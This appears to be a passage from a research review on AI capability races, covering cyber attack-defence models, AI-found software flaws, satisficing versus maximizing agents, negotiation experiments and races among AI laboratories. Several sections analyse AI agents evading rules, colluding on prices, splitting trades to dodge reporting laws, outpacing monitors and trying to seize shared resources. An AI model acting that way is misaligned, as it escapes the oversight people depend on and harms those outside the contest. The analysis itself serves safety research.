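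The software model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. If programs grow as fast as both sides' compute, so that N, A and D all double, the number of flaws only the attacker knows doubles too. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated searching to favour defence decisively only if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear. Defenders would also benefit if AI tools led both sides to the same flaws, so the short-term effect of automation is uncertain.

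### Defences that lose their effect

Attackers can also use AI to get around the defences they meet. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, adds this to a contest success function. The chance that an attack succeeds is

q = q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)·d·s)]

Here a and d are the amounts of AI that the attacker and defender deploy, and q₀ is the chance of success before either deploys any. AI multiplies the strength of attacks by h(a), which starts at 1. The effectiveness of defensive AI, δ(a), starts at δ₀ and falls as the attacker adapts. The variable s measures how much information the defender gets from its systems.

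Bono's arms race ratio, R, is the effect of one more unit of attacking AI divided by the effect of one more unit of defensive AI. When R is below 1, the defender's next unit matters more. Before either side has deployed any AI,

R₀ = α / (δ₀s)

where α is the rate at which the first AI strengthens attacks. Once the race is under way,

R = h′(a)(1 + δ(a)ds) / (h(a)δ(a)s) + |δ′(a)|d / δ(a)

The first part reflects stronger attacks and the second reflects weakening defences. Both grow with d, so a defender's early advantage can shrink as the defender invests.

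Suppose α is 0.5, δ₀ and s are 1, and δ initially falls by 0.5 per unit of attacking AI. R then starts at 0.5. If the defender deploys one unit before the attacker deploys any, R rises to 1.5. Half of this increase comes from diminishing returns, and half from giving the attacker a defence to weaken. The defender's unit still makes it safer, cutting the risk from, say, 50 per cent to 33, but the attacker's next unit now has more effect than the defender's.

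The same formula can show what could happen if both sides' use of AI grows equally. Suppose h(a) is √(1 + a) and δ(a) is 1/(1 + a/2), which fit the numbers above. If each side deploys one unit of AI, the attacker's chance of success falls from 50 to 46 per cent. At 10 units each it is 55 per cent, and at 100 it is 77 per cent. Growth helps defenders first and attackers later because the attacker's adaptation limits what the defence can add while attacks keep getting stronger. This is the reverse of the pattern for software flaws. Different curves would give different results, and Bono does not fit the model to data.

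Bono's main result is that R₀ depends on how useful warnings from one system are in protecting others. If a company divides a fixed capacity to process warnings among ten kinds of system, such as email, cloud accounts and laptops, R₀ in the example rises from 0.5 to 5, but it stays at 0.5 if warnings from each system are fully useful in protecting the others. Bono argues that organizations share too few warnings with each other, because most of the benefit goes to others, and spend too much on private defences that merely divert attackers elsewhere.

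The model has one attacker and one defender, who pay constant prices for AI, and it treats the company's systems as identical. Under these assumptions, the race settles at a single equilibrium if defences don't erode too quickly.

### Capability that accumulates

A race may have no stable balance if each side's gains build on earlier ones. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model this in their last chapter. They separate losses that a financial firm can reverse from extreme losses that it cannot. Monitoring limits the reversible losses, but only if it keeps pace with the attackers. If their capability grows at a rate g, the total cost of monitoring in today's money is

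C = k / (r − g)

where k is the yearly cost at the start and r is the rate at which the firm discounts future costs. In the authors' illustrative example, k is 0.5 and r is 10 per cent a year. Monitoring costs 5 if attackers never improve and 50 if they improve by 9 per cent a year. Removing a dangerous power from an AI agent altogether, such as permission to make certain payments, costs 2 in either case.

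In this model, monitoring can't prevent extreme losses because it comes too late to stop an irreversible action. The risk of such losses rises with the attackers' capability unless the firm has removed or restricted what its agents can do. Nagaraj and Lee therefore conclude that the attackers' advantage in extreme losses compounds.

Firms can also build up partial safeguards, while more capable attackers keep finding new ways to do harm. The two sides balance at only one point in the model, and that balance is unstable. From almost any other starting point, either the safeguards accumulate and the attackers' capability fades, or the safeguards run out and the attackers' capability grows without limit. In Red Queen dynamics, by contrast, both sides improve and stay level.

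This conclusion depends partly on the model leaving out the equal-gain premise. The defender accumulates safeguards, but its AI capability doesn't grow and the price of monitoring stays constant. If that price fell as fast as the attacker's capability grew, the two changes would cancel and monitoring would cost 5 at any growth rate. The risk of extreme losses would still grow, since monitoring doesn't affect it. The model also has only one attacker and no chance events.

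The attackers' growth rate is hard to estimate. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that pace too. These measurements don't correspond directly to Nagaraj and Lee's variable, but if attackers' capability grew that fast forever, no finite budget would pay for monitoring.

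### A head start for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations to secure their software, because it expected similar capabilities to spread soon. Defenders quickly found many more flaws. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious ones, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. An older Claude model had found less than a tenth as many in a comparable scan of an earlier version.

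How much of this came from the model itself is less clear. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws was uncertain. In May, 21 major organizations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But the project also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found only one minor flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts this result for a defender that has already found nearly every flaw.

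Fixing the flaws took longer than finding them. By the May update, maintainers of open-source software had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding details.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, so their result changes if defenders fix only half of the flaws they find. With ten flaws, the attacker can use 3.75 on average when each side has found five, and five when each side has found all ten. More searching by both sides then always helps the attacker, and the later stage that favours defenders never occurs.

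The head start was also short. By mid-May, outside tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). In late June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, jointly warned about AI. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep such capabilities from malicious users.

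Attackers' gains were harder to see. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) described a more measured mood among security specialists a month after the release. Axios reported that the models still needed skilled people to direct them and check their work, which may be one reason. But attackers were expected to get comparable tools later, so a few quiet weeks are weak evidence of how the race will go.

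### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, defenders had to act quickly to fix two serious flaws, both more than a decade old, in PHP, a programming language that some 70 per cent of websites use. Whittaker (2026) recounts in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers found several PHP bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they didn't seem exploitable. In 2026, a team at the security firm Calif used AI to show that the bugs were exploitable, and privately told the PHP Foundation.

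PHP released emergency patches on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reported that day that several security companies had already seen attempts to exploit the flaws. OpenAI still presented the case as a success for defenders because AI had found the flaws before attackers did. It called them "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Nine days after the patches, Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacking.

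Defenders gained months of warning, but little of that lead was left when the patches came out. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that PHP's small team of maintainers knew about the problem in 2024, so defenders had also wasted a much longer lead. AI showed that the neglected bug was dangerous, which gave the maintainers a reason to fix it.

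The lack of mass hacking is only weak evidence that fast patching worked, because if the flaws were less dangerous than people feared, slower defenders might also have avoided being hacked. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) was still asking in December whether the industry had overreacted.

### Organizations that adopt defences slowly

Even if the best defenders keep pace with attackers, many others may not. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls these "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. In a British government survey, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent used two-factor authentication.

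Murphy and Stone object that models like Garfinkel and Dafoe's are of little use for understanding firms that hardly invest in defence, because the models compare what each side gets for its investment. Many of these firms have stayed safe only because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets. Suppose an attack on a small firm would bring in $2,000 but takes $10,000 worth of skilled labour, so nobody attempts it. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the attack becomes profitable, even though the firm's defences are no worse.

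Besides limited budgets, poor maintenance and weak incentives leave defenders exposed. The credit agency Equifax had a security department, and an audit had identified eight weaknesses in how it installed patches. It still left one old application unpatched for months in 2017, and attackers took the records of about 148 million Americans. Firms also bear only part of the harm when they lose other people's data, so they have less reason to improve than the total harm would justify, like the fox in the life-dinner principle.

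Slow adopters get some protection from others. A firm that keeps its data with a large cloud provider benefits from that provider's security, and PHP's patches were available to every website at once. But someone still has to install a patch, and once it is released, attackers can use it to locate the flaw. If attackers need a month to exploit a newly announced flaw, a firm that installs patches after two weeks is safe. If AI cuts that month to a day, the same firm is exposed for 13 days. Murphy and Stone therefore argue that trailing firms will have to patch faster than today's best defenders do.

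## Whether racing keeps agents satisficing, and who bears the cost

Even if AI agents stay as limited relative to their rivals as before, despite the exceptions in trading and cyber conflict, they won't necessarily keep accepting good-enough options, contrary to the satisficing premise. An agent can fall short of the best result while trying as hard as it can, and one that does stop early tends to lose ground to rivals that don't. Much of the burden of such a race falls on people who are not in it.

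### Stopping early and falling short

Simon's satisficer stops searching once an option meets its standard, even if it could search further. A bounded maximizer looks for the best option until its compute or time runs out, then takes the best it has found. People sometimes call both satisficers because both usually end up with less than the best.

Satisficers and bounded maximizers use extra compute differently. If each agent has to book a flight and the satisficer accepts any fare below $500, then with twice as much compute the satisficer finds such a fare sooner and stops, while the bounded maximizer checks twice as many flights.

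An agent with a fixed relative bound may be satisficing or optimizing. For example, a Hex program that wins half its games against an equal rival can have a relative bound of 50 points while using all its compute to look for the best move. It loses the other half because its rival does the same.

The difference matters a great deal for safety. A satisficer may happen on a harmful plan, but once it has an adequate plan, it doesn't look for a more extreme one that scores higher. A bounded maximizer keeps looking, and cheaper compute lets it consider more plans.

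### An agent that stops while its rival keeps searching

Suppose two trading programs compete for trades worth $4,000 a day, and each wins trades in proportion to its compute. At first each uses one unit of compute a day, which costs $1,000, and makes a $1,000 profit. The first program stops searching when it finds a trade that would have earned $50 at last year's prices, and one unit is enough for that. When compute gets cheaper, it still uses one unit and keeps the savings.

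Its rival buys whatever amount brings the most profit. With b units it wins b/(b + 1) of the trades, so at a price of w per unit its profit is

4,000 · b/(b + 1) − w·b

This is highest when b = √(4,000/w) − 1.

| Price of one unit | Rival's units | First program's share of trades | First program's daily profit | Rival's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 | 50% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $250 | 3 | 25% | $750 | $2,250 |
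| $62.50 | 7 | 12.5% | $438 | $3,063 |
| $15.63 | 15 | 6.25% | $234 | $3,516 |

The first program's share halves each time the price falls to a quarter. If it had also bought the most profitable amount of compute, both programs would have kept making $1,000 a day at every price, because equal rivals spend the same amount of money on compute whatever it costs.

The first program's relative bound also grows, from 50 points to about 94, so the two conclusions of the argument about AI can't both be true in this contest. A relative bound stays fixed only if the agent uses its extra compute as its rival does, and a fixed standard prevents the agent from doing so.

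If the first program's standard is instead to win half the trades, which depends on how well its rival does, the program has to match every purchase of computing the rival makes. It is still a satisficer by definition, but it searches as much as the maximizer does. Simon's firms lower their standards when they can't meet them, and a program that did the same would accept a shrinking share of the trades.

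### Whether competition removes agents that hold back

The first program makes a profit in every row of the table because its costs fall along with its income. Whether it survives depends on its other costs. If each program also pays $300 a day for a connection to the exchange, the first is losing money by the last row, while its rival still makes over $3,200 a day.

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that markets keep profitable firms and eliminate unprofitable ones, whatever their owners intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road would still be moving, though none of them had planned it.

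To survive, a firm has to beat its actual competitors, which may be much easier than doing as well as possible. Alchian noted that the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. Satisficers can therefore survive among other satisficers, at least until one rival starts searching harder. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, point out that a market can't select maximizers if there are none. They also cite Stephen Enke, who argued in 1951 that under active competition, only firms close to maximizing profit survive in the long run.

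Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies similar reasoning to AI agents. Some companies might tell their agents never to break the law, while others might tell them only to avoid getting caught. The second kind of agent has more options, so it does better whenever breaking the law unnoticed is profitable. Companies with less successful agents copy the more successful ones, so weak constraints spread even if some developers build careful agents. A rule to stop searching early also removes options, so the same pressure should act against it.

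Agents that maximize profit do not always survive best. Dutta and Radner (1998) prove in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* that an entrepreneur who maximizes the expected total of discounted dividends is sure to fail in finite time. As Blume and Easley explain, this policy limits how much the firm keeps in reserve, so a long enough run of losses bankrupts it. Selection may therefore favour owners who keep larger reserves, but such an owner can still have an agent that searches as hard as it can.

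Selection can also favour agents that compete harder than profit would justify. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that a firm with market power may outlast its rivals by hurting them more than it hurts itself. If one of the trading programs buys a second unit at the original price of $1,000, its daily profit falls from $1,000 to $667, but its rival's falls to $333. If the market eliminates whichever program earns less, the wasteful purchase improves the buyer's chance of survival.

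In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that AI development is more like breeding domestic animals than evolution in the wild. People choose which systems to copy, and they can choose docile and obedient ones even in a ruthless market. Developers also borrow ideas from competitors and redesign systems from scratch, whereas evolution in the wild works mostly through small changes passed from parents to offspring. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where the environment selects which AIs reproduce.

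The breeding analogy works better as a reply to fears of selfish AI than as support for the premise that agents satisfice. Breeders have made racehorses both tame and fast, and a firm that wants an obedient trading program also wants one that finds the best trades.

### Where restraint can survive

Luck weakens selection. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel: two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted for decades may likewise have survived by chance while satisficing the whole time.

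Some agents have no close rivals. A water company's billing program can settle for adequate results for years if customers have nowhere else to go. The same is true of an agent whose owner doesn't depend on its profits.

An agent may also stop searching because going on would cost more than it could gain. But a maximizer would also stop then, as in Savage's example of a bet on a digit of pi, where computing the digit can cost more than the bet is worth. Cheaper compute makes longer searches worthwhile, though delay can still do harm when compute is almost free, so urgent decisions may remain rough.

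The most dependable restraint comes from goals that a fixed result satisfies. An agent whose only task is to file a tax return by Friday is finished once it files, and it loses nothing if a rival files sooner. Goals such as profit, market share or rank have no such end. A limited goal can keep an agent satisficing as compute gets cheaper, whether or not the agent has rivals.

### How hard language models search when they bargain

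Language models sometimes satisfice even when their instructions tell them to maximize. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and homes. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model. The researchers told each buyer to get the lowest possible price and gave it one of five budgets. When the budget was at or above the retail price, buyers tended to accept the seller's offer as soon as they could afford it. The average discount differed by almost 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest budgets. The models evidently treated the budget as an aspiration level.

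More capable models seem to satisfice less. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract in which only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. The strongest of their nine models took an average of 3.25 rounds to reach a deal, and the weakest took 2.75. The strongest models' deals created 98.9 per cent of the value of an ideal contract, compared with 91.0 per cent for the weakest. Liang and Xu suggest that capable models keep making and rejecting proposals instead of settling for a rough first offer.

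This is some evidence against the satisficing premise, though half a round is a small difference and the models differ in more than compute. Searching longer was also not always wise. When Liang and Xu accounted for delay, slow bargaining wasted 21 to 34 per cent of the possible value across all the models.

### People, institutions and rules outside the race

A person who haggles without an agent doesn't get better at it when compute gets cheaper. Two selling agents can stay level with each other while both get better at making that person pay more. The person is like the old Hex player, which almost always loses to its successors.

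People were not clearly behind language models in 2025. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, published that year, compared people, language models and Bayesian agents. In one bargaining game, groups of people and groups of OpenAI's GPT-4o both achieved between 54 and 69 per cent of the best possible joint gain, while the Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 per cent. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models have replaced it while people have stayed the same.

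Institutions can fall behind too. Suppose a regulator has enough staff to check 300 trades a day. If agents make 3,000 trades a day, the regulator can check a tenth of them. If cheaper compute lets the agents make 3 million, the regulator can check only one in 10,000, even if the agents remain evenly matched with each other.

A fixed rule has an even greater disadvantage, because finding a way around it is a fixed task. If a law requires firms to report trades above $10,000, agents can search through ways to split large trades for one that works. The agents' bound on this task shrinks as their compute grows. Legislators can revise the law and regulators can buy their own agents, but a trading firm can usually buy compute faster. The Red Queen Gödel Machine avoids the problem by replacing its evaluator as its agents improve, but few public institutions work that way.

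### Bargaining through a weaker agent

People who have agents can also fall behind. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings. Each had a $100 budget, and nobody could intervene once trading began. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. The trades in one of the all-Opus markets were real, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

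In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are large differences when the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

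People whose agent was Haiku mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. People who can't tell that their agent is getting worse deals have little reason to upgrade it, so market pressure may not close the gap. But this was a low-stakes pilot with volunteers from an AI company.

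Zhu and colleagues found that weaker models paid 1 to 2 per cent more as buyers and earned 7 to 14 per cent less as sellers than DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models they tested, did in the same roles. Some also ignored their instructions. The small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget almost 12 per cent of the time.

Differences in capability don't always predict who gets the better deal. Zhu and colleagues found that larger Qwen models consistently beat smaller ones, but *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports no such pattern across most of the models tested. In Liang and Xu's experiment, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini cut the buyer's share of the gains from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent. Yet the strongest Qwen model kept only 27 per cent when it sold to other companies' strongest models. The ratio premise therefore describes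 bargaining poorly, at least between models from different companies.

Weaker agents can benefit from trading with stronger ones when they exchange work instead of arguing over a price. *Diagon* (2026) compared agents that did every task themselves with agents that could pay others to do tasks. Wealth was more equal when agents could pay each other. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one agent has everything, was 0.33 instead of 0.42.

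*Agentic Inequality* (2025) points out that people may also differ in how many agents they have, and that some may have none. It adds that widely available agents could reduce existing disadvantages by doing work that once required expensive experts. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes two proposed remedies for unequal bargaining: giving everyone a basic agent, and restricting agents to dealing with others of similar capability. The second would make contests even again, but it might shut people with weak agents out of the best deals.

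### Races that endanger everyone

Some harms of racing fall on everyone, whatever agents they have. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory's chance of winning depends only on how much earlier or later than the others it finishes, so if three equal laboratories all move at the same speed, each has a one-in-three chance, however fast they go.

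In Gan's main example, three racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 per cent. When all three race, none of them improves its odds of winning the prize.

They race mainly because each laboratory could improve its own odds by getting ahead of the others. Each also bears only part of the danger it creates, but that alone would not make them race so fast. If speed had no effect on who won the prize, they would take 55 months. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it lowers H by at least

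N·r + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.083, of which the contest for the prize accounts for 0.075. Under the common rule the threshold is only r, or 0.0025, because no laboratory loses its place when all are delayed. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule does, because its rivals slow down only partly.

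These figures are illustrations of a mechanism, not forecasts. The 18 months and 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that the laboratories would race at that speed. The common rule also counts only the laboratories' own losses. People outside the industry, who would suffer in the catastrophe without sharing the prize, might want even slower development.

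Maximizers can stop racing if the danger is great enough and they can see each other stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to permanently stop developing a technology. If a firm learns immediately that its rival has stopped, the race ends once the danger outweighs the profit from continuing alone. If firms learn this too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes. In one version, where each firm would prefer to stop if the other did, disaster is certain if neither is confident enough that its rival is rational rather than a type that never stops.

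In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause and resume while safety research catches up. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and firms can't sustain restraint. When it is high, they hold back, and at levels in between, either can happen. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. In both models, firms hold back because they fear a shared disaster, not because their compute is limited.

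People who are losing may take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind in a simulated race chose unsafe development more often. If real developers react the same way, a lopsided race could be more dangerous than a close one, even if the leader is careful.

### Problems that do not fight back

A mathematical problem doesn't get harder when computers improve. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* reports that the result came with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation, using a core algorithm that a Claude model had found without human input.

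The same month, OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch. *New Math from OpenAI*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that its model had attempted about 4,000. The model was still far from perfect, but AI could do considerably more than before, while two leading developers remained close rivals. This fits the first conclusion of the argument about AI, that absolute capability grows while relative standing stays level.

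Mathematics can suit satisficers, because an agent can stop once it has found a correct proof. But developers still compete to publish first, which gives them a reason to make their agents search faster and on more problems.

Some harmful tasks also lack an opponent. The chemistry of a poison doesn't change in response to attempts to make it. Unless rivals use their own compute to detect or stop such an attempt, a malicious user gets the full benefit of cheaper compute.

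### Rivals that keep one another in check

The best argument that evenly matched agents are safe does not assume that they satisfice. Suppose ten agents have equal compute, and one tries to seize resources that all ten depend on. If the other nine resist together, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total compute (the ratio form with an exponent of 1), the attempt has a one in ten chance of success. That chance stays the same if all ten get 1,000 times as much compute. Every agent could be a maximizer without any coming to dominate, and each would have a selfish reason to watch the others.

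This works only if the agents stay roughly equal. An agent with ten times the compute of each of the other nine has slightly more than all of them combined, and its chance of success rises to 53 per cent. The nine also have to act together, since any one of them alone would lose to it ten times out of eleven.

Failed attempts must have consequences as well. An equal agent that can retry without penalty will more likely than not succeed within seven attempts. The others must also notice each attempt in time to stop it, and a single success must not do permanent damage.

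The agents must also prefer opposing one another to making a deal. Pricing agents built on the same model sometimes kept prices high together, especially in small groups, and powerful agents might divide resources among themselves in the same way. A larger and more varied group would make this harder, but adding competitors can speed up a dangerous race in Gan's model, where a fourth laboratory raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 81 per cent.

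Even if no agent dominates, people are safe only if the rivalry benefits them. Sellers who compete for customers have to offer good prices, so a buyer who can easily switch sellers benefits without owning any compute. People who are nobody's customers don't have this protection; for example, ten agents could stop each other from taking control of a river and still all pollute it.
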